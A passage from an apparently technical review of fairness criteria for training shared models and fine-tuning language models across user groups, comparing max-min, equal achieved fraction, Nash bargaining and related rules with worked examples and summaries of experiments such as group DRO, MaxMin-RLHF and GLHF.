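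One reply is to measure improvement from a neutral baseline. Han and colleagues recommend a trivial predictor, such as one that always gives the average outcome. They warn against a baseline that already represents a compromise between groups, such as a model trained on everyone's data, because the headroom then partly reflects that compromise. By that standard, the reference policy in fine-tuning is usually a poor choice, though Han and colleagues allow an existing model as the baseline in some applications if it clearly represents the situation before a change. For a test with four answer options, the neutral baseline could be 25%, the score from guessing. In the example, this raises B to 66.25 but lowers A to 73.75, below its current score.

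Developers can choose the baseline for measuring fairness separately from the policy that sets the KL penalty, and they can add a no-harm condition as a constraint. Doing both gives (80, 60). This looks like the best answer to the objection, because B does better than it would if developers measured its progress from the biased reference, and no group loses performance it already had. A still benefits somewhat from its head start, since without the constraint it would end up at 73.75.

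A low estimate of a group's best score is harder to correct. Suppose there is so little data for group B that a model trained on it alone reaches only 50, and developers take this as B's best. The achieved fraction then selects (90, 50), and both groups appear to have achieved 100% of what was possible. A neutral baseline would not fix this, because the error is in the estimate of B's best score. Developers can check for this error by looking for another model of similar size that serves the group better. If there is one, the group has more headroom than they estimated from their own training run.

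## Where the criteria conflict and where they agree

Suppose the reference policy scores 80 for group A and 40 for group B. Training can raise A to at most 90 and B to at most 60, but the groups compete for the model's capacity, so no model does both:

$$A \le 90, \qquad B \le 60, \qquad A + \tfrac12 B \le 115.$$

The Pareto frontier is the line from (90, 50) to (85, 60), along which B gains two points for every point A loses. Any lower pair of scores is also reachable.

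### What each rule chooses

- The average with 90:10 weights is highest at one end of the line. It is 86 at (90, 50) and 82.5 at (85, 60), so the choice is (90, 50). The other end would win only if A's weight were below two thirds.
- Under max-min, B has the lower score everywhere on the frontier, so B goes to its limit of 60. The minimum is then 60 whether A gets 60 or 85, and breaking the tie by the second-lowest score gives (85, 60).
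- Exact equality cannot go above B's limit, so the best it can do is (60, 60).
- If both groups gain $t$ points, the capacity limit becomes $100 + 1.5t \le 115$. The largest equal gain is 10 points, which gives (90, 50).
- The largest possible gains are 10 points for A and 20 for B. If both groups achieve a fraction $\rho$ of these, the limit becomes $100 + 20\rho \le 115$, so $\rho$ is 75% and the scores are (87.5, 55).

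Now suppose B can reach 80, with the other limits unchanged. The frontier then runs from (90, 50) to (75, 80). Max-min selects the point where both groups have the same score $s$, so $1.5s = 115$ and each scores about 76.7. B's largest possible gain is now 40 points, so giving both groups the same fraction $\rho$ of their largest possible gains requires $100 + 30\rho \le 115$. The highest feasible fraction is 50%, which gives scores of (85, 60).

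| Rule | B can reach 60 | B can reach 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Average, 90:10 weights | (90, 50) | (90, 50) |
| Max-min | (85, 60) | (76.7, 76.7) |
| Exact equality | (60, 60) | (76.7, 76.7) |
| Equal absolute gain | (90, 50) | (90, 50) |
| Equal achieved fraction | (87.5, 55) | (85, 60) |
| Smallest highest regret | (86.7, 56.7) | (80, 70) |

### The conflicts

Max-min conflicts with the no-harm condition. When B can reach 80, achieving the highest possible minimum lowers A's score to 3.3 points below what it was before fine-tuning. Developers can forbid that loss, but the highest possible minimum then drops to 70, at (80, 70), and B scores 6.7 points lower than it would under max-min. Max-min can lower a group's score only if the group's reference score is above the highest minimum that training can reach, because every group scores at least that minimum.

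Equality conflicts with efficiency when B's limit is 60. Choosing any equal outcome over (85, 60) lowers A's score by at least 25 points without raising B's, which is called levelling down. When B's limit is 80, the conflict disappears because the frontier contains a point where the scores are equal.

Uniform improvement conflicts with closing gaps. The reference policy has a gap of 40 points. Equal absolute gains leave it at 40, and equal fractions reduce it to 32.5 in the first case and 25 in the second, where max-min reduces it to zero. If both groups achieve a fraction $\rho$, the new gap is

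$$(1-\rho)\times(\text{gap under the reference}) + \rho\times(\text{gap between the best scores}).$$

Giving each group the same fraction of its possible improvement narrows a gap only if the groups' best scores are closer together than their reference scores. If group A could reach 100 and group B only 50, any equal fraction would widen the gap.

### Axioms that separate the rules

Bargaining theory compares rules by the general properties, or axioms, that they satisfy. Han and colleagues apply these to groups sharing a model:

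- Pareto optimality: no reachable model is better for one group and at least as good for the rest.
- Symmetry: swapping the groups' names only swaps their scores.
- Scale invariance: putting one group's scores on a different linear scale does not change which model the rule chooses.
- Individual monotonicity: if more outcomes become reachable and the other groups' best scores stay the same, this group does no worse.
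- Strong monotonicity: if more outcomes become reachable, no group does worse.

An average weighted by group size fails symmetry. Max-min and equal absolute gains fail scale invariance. Suppose in the first case developers mark B's test out of 200 instead of 100, which doubles B's scores. Max-min would now choose (90, 100) over (85, 120), because its minimum is 90 rather than 85. On the old scale, these outcomes are (90, 50) and (85, 60), so the change in marking lowers B's score by 10 points. Equal fractions still give each group 75%.

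For two groups, the equal achieved fraction is the only rule that satisfies the first four axioms. The proof uses scale invariance to measure each group's score as an achieved fraction, with the reference at (0, 0) and each group's best at 100%. Let $\rho$ be the highest fraction that both groups can reach together, and take a smaller set of models that contains only (100%, 0), (0, 100%), $(\rho, \rho)$ and everything between or below them. The two groups are interchangeable in this set, so a symmetric and efficient rule must choose $(\rho, \rho)$. The full set contains the smaller one and has the same best score for each group, so individual monotonicity guarantees each group at least $\rho$ in the full set. Neither group can get more without the other getting less, because $(\rho, \rho)$ is on the full set's frontier.

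Individual monotonicity does not guarantee that a richer class of models benefits every group, although Han and colleagues describe it that way. In the example, raising B's limit from 60 to 80 removes no outcomes, yet A's score under equal fractions falls from 87.5 to 85. The axiom protects B, because A's best score is still 90, but not A, because B's best score has changed.

Strong monotonicity would protect both groups, but no rule can satisfy both it and Pareto optimality. If training can reach only (85, 60) and anything below it, a Pareto-optimal rule must choose (85, 60). Likewise, the rule must choose (90, 50) if training can reach only that point and anything below it. The first case of the example contains both of these sets, so strong monotonicity would require at least 90 for A and 60 for B, which exceeds the capacity limit.

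All the rules in this table are symmetric. The entries are for two groups and assume a frontier without breaks or inward dents.

| Rule | Pareto optimality | Scale invariance | Individual monotonicity | Strong monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal achieved fraction | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nash's product | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Equal absolute gain | Not always | No | Yes | Yes |
| Exact equality | Not always | No | Yes | Yes |
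| Max-min with ties broken | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Han and colleagues suggest that developers choose a rule by deciding which axioms matter for their application, and they do not claim that their own rule is best everywhere. Someone who values strong monotonicity over scale invariance, for example, would choose equal absolute gains. This advice is useful but incomplete, because none of the five axioms requires that a group not fall below its reference score or that a large gap be judged worse than a small one. These are the concerns that usually lead people to look for a fairness criterion.

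### Nash's product

The mathematician John Nash proposed a different solution to the bargaining problem in 1950. Among the outcomes that leave nobody below the reference, choose the one with the largest product of gains. In the example, that means maximising

$$(A - 80)(B - 40).$$

In the first case, where B can reach 60, the answer is (87.5, 55), the same as for equal fractions. This is because the two groups are interchangeable when measured in achieved fractions, so any rule that is efficient, symmetric and scale-invariant must give them 75% each.

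When B's limit rises to 80, Nash's choice stays at (87.5, 55), while the equal-fractions choice moves to (85, 60). Nash's rule satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, the axiom that removing outcomes a rule did not choose never changes its choice. The equal-fractions rule violates it, because if B's scores above 60 then become unreachable, its choice changes to (87.5, 55) even though (85, 60) is still available. Whether this is a fault depends on whether B's unused potential should count in B's favour. There is a good case that it should when groups differ in how much a model could do for them.

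Nash's rule lacks individual monotonicity, so a group can lose even when training only adds options. Suppose groups A and B can each gain up to 10 points, and the best compromise gives both 7.5, with a product of 56.25. Better training then makes it possible for A to gain 10 and B to gain 7. The product of those gains is 70, so Nash's rule switches to them and B loses half a point. Under equal fractions, the same improvement would raise both groups to about 7.7. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) describes a general tendency for Nash's solution to react more strongly when one side has a bargaining advantage. It also cites some experimental evidence that people prefer outcomes closer to equal fractions, though those people were bargaining for themselves and not sharing a model.

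### A Nash-style objective for a language model

Language models that adapt to their users can become less accurate for some of them. *TriAlign* (Nguyen, Luo et al., 2026) cites a model that answered 62% of objective questions correctly for Obama supporters and 54% for Trump supporters. *TriAlign* trains Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to adapt its style to each user without changing the facts. The groups are 75 demographic descriptions, such as an age band or a social class, represented by fictional personas.

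To produce training data, eight copies of the model answer the same question for users from different groups, see feedback comparing their answers, and revise them over up to four turns. Each answer earns reward for being correct and for suiting the user's style, minus a penalty for differing in correctness from the average of the eight. If $R_i$ is the total reward for group $i$, with later turns discounted, the objective is the expected value of

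$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[R_i + \lambda \log(R_i + \epsilon)\big],$$

where $m$ is the number of groups, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the Nash term and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. The sum of logarithms is the logarithm of the product, hence the connection to Nash. Raising a group's reward from 0.2 to 0.3 adds more to it than raising another's from 0.8 to 0.9.

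This differs from Nash's solution in measuring rewards from roughly zero rather than from the disagreement point. It also keeps the ordinary average, so a group can end up below the reference policy if others gain enough. The penalty for inconsistency, like the balanced criterion it comes from, can reward worse performance. If only one of eight answers is right, making that answer wrong would raise the total reward whenever the penalty's weight is above 0.57.

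The conversion into a training loss weakens the link further. Each response's weight includes the factor $(Q+\epsilon)^{\lambda/\beta}$, where $Q$ is the response's estimated future reward and $\beta$ controls how far training may move from the existing data. This factor is larger for responses with a higher estimated reward, whichever group they are for, so it does not by itself direct more training to a group that is behind.

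Even so, removing the Nash term made the results worse. The table gives average and worst-group accuracy on StereoSet, a test of social bias, and MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. Only the StereoSet prompts included the user's preferred style.

| Model | StereoSet, average | StereoSet, worst group | MMLU-Pro, average | MMLU-Pro, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7% | 21.7% | 76.7% | 71.4% |
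| Without the Nash term | 70.8% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 71.3% |
| Without the consistency penalty | 73.9% | 68.4% | 77.8% | 74.3% |
| Full method | 78.8% | 77.3% | 80.5% | 80.0% |

On MMLU-Pro, training without the Nash term raised average accuracy but not the worst group's. The full method brought the worst group within half a point of the average. The gap was larger when the MMLU-Pro prompts did state a style. Average accuracy was then 83.1% and the worst group's was 75.7%, a gap of 7.4 points, compared with 8.1 before training. Nguyen and colleagues ran each experiment only twice, and language models wrote the personas, so these results are weak evidence of how the method would affect real members of these groups.

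### More than two groups

With as few as three groups, no rule can satisfy Pareto optimality, symmetry and individual monotonicity together, as the economist Alvin Roth showed in 1979. Suppose groups 1 and 2 compete, so that their achieved fractions add up to at most 100%, while group 3 can reach 100% regardless of the other two. An efficient rule then gives group 3 its full 100%. Now suppose a new training method allows any combination in which the three fractions add up to at most 200%. All the old outcomes are still reachable, and each group's best score is unchanged. But the groups are now interchangeable, so an efficient and symmetric rule must give each one 67%. Group 3 loses a third of its gain, which violates individual monotonicity.

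Maximising the lowest fraction can also miss possible gains for other groups. Before the new method, (50%, 50%, 50%) and (50%, 50%, 100%) tie because they have the same minimum. Han and colleagues break such ties with the leximin refinement, which compares the second-lowest fraction, then the third-lowest, and so on. It selects (50%, 50%, 100%) before the new method and 67% for each group afterwards.

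Leximin satisfies Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and a weaker form of individual monotonicity. When new outcomes appear, the weaker form protects a group only if the combinations of scores open to the *other* groups stay the same. The new training method changed those combinations for groups 1 and 2, which could previously share 100% between them and can now both have 100% if group 3 gets nothing. Group 3 therefore loses the protection. Han and colleagues show that leximin is the only rule that satisfies these four axioms and one further condition about irrelevant alternatives.

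If the loss is strictly convex, meaning that a mixture of two different models always has a lower loss than the average of their losses, only one model remains after the first step. With neural networks, several models may remain, so developers would have to solve a series of training problems, holding the lowest fractions in place while raising the next. Han and colleagues leave open how to do this efficiently for many groups.

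### When each group can have its own best policy

Most of these disagreements come from the capacity limit. Without it, the feasible set in the first case of the example would be a rectangle with its corner at (90, 60). The average, max-min with ties broken, equal achieved fractions, Nash's product and regret, which is zero there, would all select that corner. Exact equality would still select (60, 60), and equal absolute gain would still select (90, 50) because A can gain only 10 points.

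A language model can in principle reach that corner if the prompt names the user's group. The lemma by Ramesh and colleagues behind this result starts from each group's KL-penalised reward. If $x_g$ is a prompt with the name of group $g$ added, and $\pi^*$ is the exact solution to the ordinary fine-tuning objective, then

$$\mathbb{E}_g[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;=\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_g[\log Z(x_g)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),$$

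with every term averaged over that group's prompts. Training cannot change the first term on the right. The second is at most zero and reaches zero when the policy equals $\pi^*$ on the group's prompts. Since no two groups share a labelled prompt, one policy can do this for all of them at once. Every group then has the highest penalised reward it could get from any policy, so all the rules that always choose an efficient outcome agree.

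The ordinary optimum may not be the only max-min solution, though. Max-min determines the policy only for the worst-served group, so a policy that is needlessly poor for the other groups can also be a max-min solution, and even here developers need to break ties.

Giving a policy each user's group label can double the average score. Suppose half the users value response 1 at one point and response 2 at zero, and the other half value them the opposite way. Without the label, a policy averages half a point per user regardless of how often it gives each response. With the label, it can give every user the response they prefer and average one point.

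### A guarantee for every group at once

That example comes from *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026), which deals with overlapping groups. If groups do not overlap, developers can learn a separate policy for each. But a user may be over 60, a nurse and a beginner at programming, and can receive only one answer. Treating every combination of $K$ groups as its own group could require up to $2^K$ policies, many with hardly any data.

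Their method, GLHF, works on one prompt with a fixed list of candidate responses. It keeps a weight and a lottery for each group, where a lottery gives every response a probability. For each user it does the following:

1. Look up the user's groups and mix their lotteries according to the weights.
2. Ask the user to compare two of the responses.
3. Shift the lotteries of those groups towards the response that won.
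4. Raise the weight of a group whose lottery did better in the comparison than the mixture, and lower it if the lottery did worse.

The final policy averages the mixtures from all the rounds. With high probability, no fixed lottery beats it by much within *any* of the groups, as long as the lottery stays within a set KL distance of the reference. "Beats" means that the group's members would choose the lottery's response more often than the policy's. If one of the two responses in each comparison comes from the current policy, the permitted margin for a group shrinks roughly in proportion to

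$$\sqrt{\frac{m-1}{T\,p_g}},$$

where $m$ is the number of responses, $T$ the number of users who gave a comparison and $p_g$ the group's share of users. Additional groups cost little, because their number enters only through a logarithm. Small groups are expensive. A group with 1% of the users needs ten times as many comparisons in total as one with 10%.

Because the reference policy is one of the lotteries in this comparison, GLHF offers a kind of no-harm guarantee, in that no group will prefer the reference's responses to the new ones by more than the permitted margin. A group's average benefit can still fall, since many users may gain slightly while a few lose a lot, and choices between two responses do not show how strong each user's preference is.

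The same problem limits what GLHF can promise about benefit. Suppose users rate responses from 0 to 1 and choose by the Bradley–Terry model, with a constant $\kappa$ for how reliably they pick the one they rate higher. With unlimited data, the average rating a group would get from its own best fixed lottery exceeds what it gets from GLHF by at most a factor of

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\kappa}+1}{e^{\kappa}-1}.$$

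At $\kappa = 1$ the factor is 1.08, so each group gets at least 92% of its benchmark. At $\kappa = 4$ the factor is 2.07, and the guaranteed share falls to 48%. The guarantee weakens as people choose more reliably, because their choices then give less information about how strongly they prefer a response. Someone who always picks the better response does so whether the difference is large or tiny. No method can improve on this factor if group membership is unrelated to people's tastes. The factor approaches 1 if nearly all of a group's members have the same favourite response and the KL limit allows the policy to give it to them.

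GLHF holds every group to its own benchmark, so it is closer to regret and the achieved fraction than to max-min. Brodkey and colleagues contrast this with group-robust DPO, which controls only the highest group loss.

The test of GLHF used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, in six overlapping groups based on characteristics such as age and coffee expertise. Each group's score was the average rating it would give under its best fixed lottery over the coffees, divided by the average rating it gave under the policy being tested. A score of 1 means that the policy matched the benchmark, and higher scores are worse. The worst group's score averaged 1.08 with GLHF, 1.12 when the coffees were served at random, and 1.28 with Nash learning from human feedback. That last method looks for a single policy that no other policy beats across the whole population, and is named after Nash's equilibrium,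 not his bargaining solution. The single policies trained on everyone's comparisons raised the average rating for the population but lowered it for several groups, so the worst group fared worse than it would have with no training.

In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six explanations of why the sky is blue while role-playing sixteen people. The worst-group figure averaged 1.07 for GLHF and 1.36 for Nash learning. These results support using group labels when people's tastes differ. They do not test whether a language model can satisfy the guarantee, because the policy was a table of probabilities for four or six fixed responses and the groups never had to share parameters.

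### What brings the conflict back

The criteria conflict again when groups want different answers to the same prompt and the prompt has no group label. The model then gives every group the same distribution of answers, so more capacity or data will not resolve the conflict.

But labels for a user's background can reduce accuracy when the right answer is the same for everyone. On AIME25, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, Nguyen and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B averaged 47.7% across groups before their training and 40.9% for the worst group. The exact difference is uncertain with so few problems, but a model that ignores the label when deciding what is true would handle such questions better.

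Limited capacity brings back a milder conflict, which shrinks as the limit rises. The capacity limit in the first case of the example is 115. If it were 118, maximizing the average would give (90, 56), max-min (88, 60) and equal fractions (89, 58), so each group's score would vary by at most four points across the criteria. At 120, all three would give (90, 60). Developers can check how close they are to this agreement by comparing the shared model with separate models trained for each group. If the shared model achieves nearly 100% of the separate model's score for every group, the choice between these criteria makes little difference.

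That check is least reliable for small groups, whose separate models have little data to learn from. Limited data also brings back the conflict between the criteria. When a group has too few examples for the model to learn its preferences from them alone, training has to rely on data from other groups, which may be wrong for this one. Collecting more comparisons from the small group helps, but with a fixed budget it leaves fewer for everyone else, so developers must again choose between average, minimum and equal progress when they decide whose data to collect.

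## Experiments on prediction models

Researchers can trace the whole Pareto frontier of a small prediction model and see which point each criterion selects. They cannot do this for large networks, so most experiments on large networks compare one criterion with ordinary training.

### Predicting income in fifty states

Han and colleagues used the 2018 American Community Survey to predict the logarithm of income for full-time, year-round workers. Each model was a linear regression with a single input: age, education, marital status, or whether the survey listed the person as the head of the household. They split each state's workers either by sex or into white and non-white, which gave 50 × 2 × 4 = 400 combinations of state, split, and input. For each combination, they fitted 10,001 models, shifting the weight in steps from one group to the other. The baseline predicted the same average income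 for everyone, and each group's best result came from a model fitted to that group alone.

The two groups' largest possible gains were often far apart. The ratio between them ranged from 0.04 to 3.48. It was close to equal (between 0.8 and 1.25) in 27% of the combinations and exceeded a factor of two in 26%. The split by race produced most of the extreme cases, as these counts of states show:

| Input | Sex: near equal | Sex: over twofold | Race: near equal | Race: over twofold |
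|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 19 | 1 | 10 | 17 |
| Education | 33 | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Marital status | 4 | 7 | 4 | 25 |
| Head of household | 26 | 3 | 0 | 43 |

Minimax regret works poorly when groups differ greatly in how much they could gain, because it compares shortfalls in absolute units. In North Dakota, with age as the input, non-white workers could gain about ten times as much as white workers. Minimax regret gave white workers an achieved fraction of −74% and non-white workers 82%, while maximising the lowest fraction gave both groups 57%. If the largest possible gain is 1 unit of error for white workers and 10 for non-white workers, the shortfalls under minimax regret are 1.74 and 1.8 units. Minimising the larger shortfall makes the two almost equal, but it gives white workers worse predictions than a model that ignores age.

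Switching to equal fractions improves predictions for white workers by 1.3, in the same units, but worsens them for non-white workers by 2.5. The average error still falls because most workers in North Dakota are white. But the average non-white worker loses about twice as much as the average white worker gains, so anyone who thinks a unit of error matters equally for everyone could object.

In all six cases that Han and colleagues examined closely, minimax regret gave the group with more to gain a larger share of its possible gain. It does not consistently favour one race or sex. With age as the input in Hawaii, predictions could improve 3.5 times as much for white workers as for non-white workers. White workers got 78% of their possible gain and non-white workers got 24%. With education as the input in North Dakota, women could gain three times as much as men, and women got 58% of their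 possible gain while men got −28%.

### What models with one input can show

These regressions have exact solutions, so the differences come from the criteria and not from training that stopped too early. They also make conflict likely, because a single straight line has to serve both groups. With all four inputs, the largest possible gains moved closer together:

| State and split | One input | Four inputs |
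|---|---|---|
| California, sex | 1.90 (marital status) | 1.22 |
| California, race | 2.14 (age) | 1.14 |
| Hawaii, race | 3.48 (age) | 1.71 |
| North Dakota, sex | 0.33 (education) | 0.53 |
| North Dakota, race | 0.10 (age) | 0.32 |

Non-white workers in North Dakota could still gain about three times as much as white workers. Han and colleagues picked these three states because their one-input ratios were very uneven, so the problem is probably smaller in the typical state.

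The ratio also does not measure conflict directly. If the same line is best for both groups, every criterion that selects an efficient model will choose it, however unequal the gains. The criteria therefore have room to disagree sharply in 26% of cases, but may do so in fewer.

Han and colleagues attribute the uneven gains to differences in how well each input predicts income. Differences in average income between groups may also contribute. The baseline is one constant for everyone, but a model fitted to one group has its own intercept, so part of that group's possible gain may come from the gap between its average income and the overall average. This would affect small groups most, since they have little influence on the overall average. Adding group membership as an input would remove that part of the conflict, because one model could then give each group its own intercept.

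### Max-min against equal errors

*Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) compared max-min training with training for equal errors. In one test, models predicted hourly bicycle rentals in Seoul, with the four seasons as groups. Equal-error training levelled down by raising the errors for winter and autumn to match the worst season's, and it helped no other season.

The second test used arrest records from Broward County, Florida, to predict who would reoffend within two years, with people grouped by race and by sex. Max-min training gave group error rates between 29.5% and 32.5%. Equal-error training gave every group an error rate of 38% to 39%, so even the worst-served group's error rate was about 6 points higher than under max-min training.

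Equality alone does not explain those 6 points. As Diana and colleagues point out, developers can reach equality by starting from the max-min model and adding errors for the better-served groups, which here would raise those groups' error rates only to 32.5%. The rest of the damage came from the restricted type of model or from the training method. Both tests measured errors on the training data, so they show what each method optimised, not how it would perform on new cases.

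A minimum standard avoids this problem. Mittelstadt and colleagues traced the frontier on Adult, a dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000. As they demanded more equal selection rates, the advantaged group's rate fell. When they instead raised the minimum rate for every group, the disadvantaged group's rate rose until it matched the advantaged group's, and then both rose together. But a higher selection rate is not always a benefit, since some of the extra positive predictions will be wrong.

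### Choosing the least unfair efficient model

BADR, the bilevel method of Tanji and colleagues, searches the frontier for the model that is least unfair by a chosen measure. They assembled eleven datasets, seven for classification and four for regression, covering subjects such as employment, credit, reoffending and school grades. Dividing the three largest by state, year and region brought the total to 785. The main comparison, on employment data, used six measures of unfairness:

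- Group variance is the variance of the group losses.
- Demographic parity is the largest difference between one group's rate of positive predictions and the average rate across groups.
- Equal opportunity is the largest gap in recall.
- Equalised odds adds the largest gap in false-alarm rates to the gap in recall.
- Disparate mistreatment is the squared covariance between group membership and the model's output.
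- Individual fairness is the typical difference in output between people from different groups who have similar outcomes.

Only group variance measures directly how equal the group losses are, so it is the closest to the balanced criterion.

Tanji and colleagues compared BADR with four other ways of choosing group weights. "Uniform sampling" gives each group's average loss the same weight, and "balanced sampling" sets weights in inverse proportion to group size. These methods are different from the uniform improvement and balanced criteria, despite the similar names. The other two methods were max-min training and "one-group fitting", which trains a model on each group separately and keeps the least unfair model.

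On the training data, BADR and max-min had the lowest unfairness overall. Uniform sampling matched them on individual fairness but did worse on the other five measures. Balanced sampling did not reliably improve on uniform sampling. On new data, BADR remained best, while max-min was sometimes much less fair on equal opportunity, demographic parity and group variance. Minimizing the worst group's training loss therefore did not guarantee similar losses across groups on new data.

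A further test measured the loss in accuracy, with men and women as the groups. The classification results are averages over 102 datasets and use individual fairness. The regression results are averages over 40 runs and use demographic parity. Lower is better in every column except accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy | Unfairness, classification | Prediction error, regression | Unfairness, regression |
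|---|---|---|---|---|
| BADR | 76.3% | 0.295 | 2.56 | 0.87 |
| Max-min | 76.3% | 0.337 | 2.53 | 1.07 |
| Uniform sampling | 76.4% | 0.343 | 2.51 | 1.10 |
| Balanced sampling | 76.3% | 0.347 | 2.52 | 1.09 |
| One-group fitting | 75.9% | 0.318 | 2.68 | 1.02 |

BADR reduced unfairness by 14% in classification and 21% in regression compared with uniform sampling, with almost no loss of accuracy. Max-min reduced it by only about 2% in each. The comparison favours BADR, which trained on the same measures that the table reports. Even a model that gave everyone the same output would score a perfect zero on both measures, which may partly explain why one-group fitting came second on unfairness despite making the least accurate predictions.

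### Large networks and regularisation

The 2019 finding of Sagawa and colleagues that group DRO needs strong regularisation in large networks comes from three datasets in which a misleading clue usually gives the right answer:

- Waterbirds has photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, mostly against matching backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.
- CelebA has photographs of celebrities, and the task is to tell whether their hair is blond. Of 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men.
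- MultiNLI has pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction, but 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs contain such a word and are implications.

With standard settings, both ordinary training and group DRO classified at least 99% of the worst group's training examples correctly, so group DRO had almost nothing to improve. Sagawa and colleagues then stopped training early so that the networks could not fit every example. The table gives accuracy on new examples from the worst group.

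| Dataset | Ordinary, standard | Group DRO, standard | Ordinary, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly under standard settings, although group DRO was 17 points ahead on Waterbirds. On CelebA and MultiNLI, group DRO made almost no difference until they stopped training early. A much stronger penalty on large parameters also helped on the image datasets, raising group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA, but it did not help on MultiNLI.

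Regularisation made ordinary training worse for the rare groups in the image datasets. Once a network can no longer fit every example, minimising average loss favours the common groups, and the choice of criterion begins to affect how well each group does.

Later work confirmed the overfitting problem. Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, trained a whole network on CelebA with a max-min objective. The worst group's accuracy was 100% on the training images and 39.3% on new ones. They then retrained only the last layer of an ordinarily trained network, using equal numbers of images from each group. This accounted for most of the improvement, raising the worst group to 73.2% on new images, and adding the max-min objective raised it to 80.3%. *STaR-DRO* (2026), which applies a related method to a language model with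 3 billion parameters, again finds that reweighting works best with strong regularisation. A stronger penalty improved results for every group and narrowed the spread between them.

Other studies suggested that group DRO might be unnecessary. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that balancing the sizes of groups or classes worked as well as the best methods of the time, with faster training and no extra tuning. They also found that group labels matter more for choosing between trained models than for training them.

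Balancing can also reduce accuracy, though. Sagawa and colleagues had already given all groups equal weight on MultiNLI, and the worst group's accuracy was 64.8%, compared with 66.4% from ordinary training. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) also reports harm from increasing the weight of small groups on MultiNLI, and attributes it to noisy examples in those groups. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO usually beat last-layer retraining but improved accuracy less than two newer methods. On one artificial dataset, group DRO corrected about half of the minority's errors but lowered the majority's accuracy.

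### How large the conflict is

On some datasets, the choice of criterion hardly matters. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) reports that ordinary logistic regression on the Adult income dataset correctly classified 92.3% of women and 80.5% of men. Max-min training changed these figures to 91.9% and 81.0%, shifts about as large as the variation between random splits of the data. Max-min favours men here because the model is less accurate for them, regardless of which group is disadvantaged in pay.

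Max-min made far more difference in the 2019 experiments. After more extensive tuning, group DRO raised the worst group's accuracy over ordinary training by 28 points on Waterbirds, 41 on CelebA and 11 on MultiNLI, while average accuracy fell by only 3.5, 2.0 and 1.4 points. The average fell so little because the groups did not need incompatible models. On CelebA, for example, a network that learns to recognise blond hair works for both sexes.

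The North Dakota regressions differ because no single line fits both groups well, so improving the fit for one group worsens it for the other. They are also the clearest evidence here that the choice of criterion can leave a group worse off than the baseline. However, these models have only two parameters, an intercept and a slope. None of the network experiments measured achieved fractions, so they don't show how far max-min and uniform improvement would diverge in a large model.

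The size of the conflict also depends on how researchers define the groups. When Mao and colleagues trained a whole CelebA network to be equally accurate for men and women, the accuracy gap on new images was 4.9 points. Splitting the same photographs by hair colour as well showed that an ordinarily trained network was right only 27% of the time for blond men.

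## Experiments on fine-tuned language models

Experiments on language models usually train for one criterion and compare the result with ordinary fine-tuning. Judging the same model by another criterion requires up to three scores for each group: the score after training, the score under the reference policy, and the best achievable score. Max-min and balance use only the first, the no-harm condition uses the first two, and the achieved fraction uses all three.

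### The first max-min experiments

Chakraborty and colleagues tested MaxMin-RLHF on two language models in 2024. GPT-2 wrote film reviews for a majority that wanted positive text and a minority that wanted concise text. Tulu2-7B, a larger chat model, answered prompts for simulated users with opposed tastes. Compared with RLHF on a single pooled reward model, max-min training raised win rates by an average of more than 16%, and raised the minority's by more than 33% without lowering the majority's. Tulu2-7B's win rates were measured against the starting model, so they also show whether each group gained from fine-tuning, though with a standard error of about 7 points.

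Also in 2024, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues used group-robust training to fine-tune Gemma-2B on survey answers from five countries. Compared with ordinary preference training, this method narrowed the differences in loss between countries and improved results for the countries where the model did worst. They measured loss and accuracy for each country, which is enough to judge the model by the max-min and balanced criteria. Neither 2024 study expressed a group's gain as a share of what that group could have gained.

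### When the worst-off group is a small minority

*SharedRep-RLHF* repeats the film-review test with minorities of different sizes. Under max-min training, the minority's results got worse as its share of the data fell. They came near the majority's only when the minority made up at least about 20% of the population.

The weak point of MaxMin-RLHF is the reward model, because it learns each group's reward from that group's comparisons alone. The bound on the error for a group shrinks with the square root of its number of comparisons. If the minority supplied 100 of a dataset's 10,000 comparisons, its bound is ten times what the whole dataset would give. Max-min training then optimizes for a poor estimate of what the minority wants.

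The proposed method assumes that groups differ in how they weigh a few common traits. If 1,000 features describe a response, MaxMin-RLHF learns 1,000 numbers for each group. With five shared traits, the proposed method learns 5,000 numbers from everyone's data and only five more for each group. Pooling data hurt the minority when it averaged the groups' preferences, but it helps here because the groups share the traits and keep their own weights.

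In tests on film reviews, mathematical reasoning and dialogue, *SharedRep-RLHF* achieved win rates up to 20% better than MaxMin-RLHF's, with the clearest advantage for small minorities. Both methods use the max-min objective, so the gain comes from better reward estimates rather than a different criterion. The film-review test also includes an oracle that uses the true rewards. It shows how much perfect reward estimates would help, but not the best score each group could get from a model of its own.

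### Raising a minority's accuracy without lowering the majority's

Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, aimed for a Pareto improvement, meaning a gain for at least one group and a loss for none. They trained reward models to predict the choices of individual users, in three stages:

1. Train one model on everyone's comparisons.
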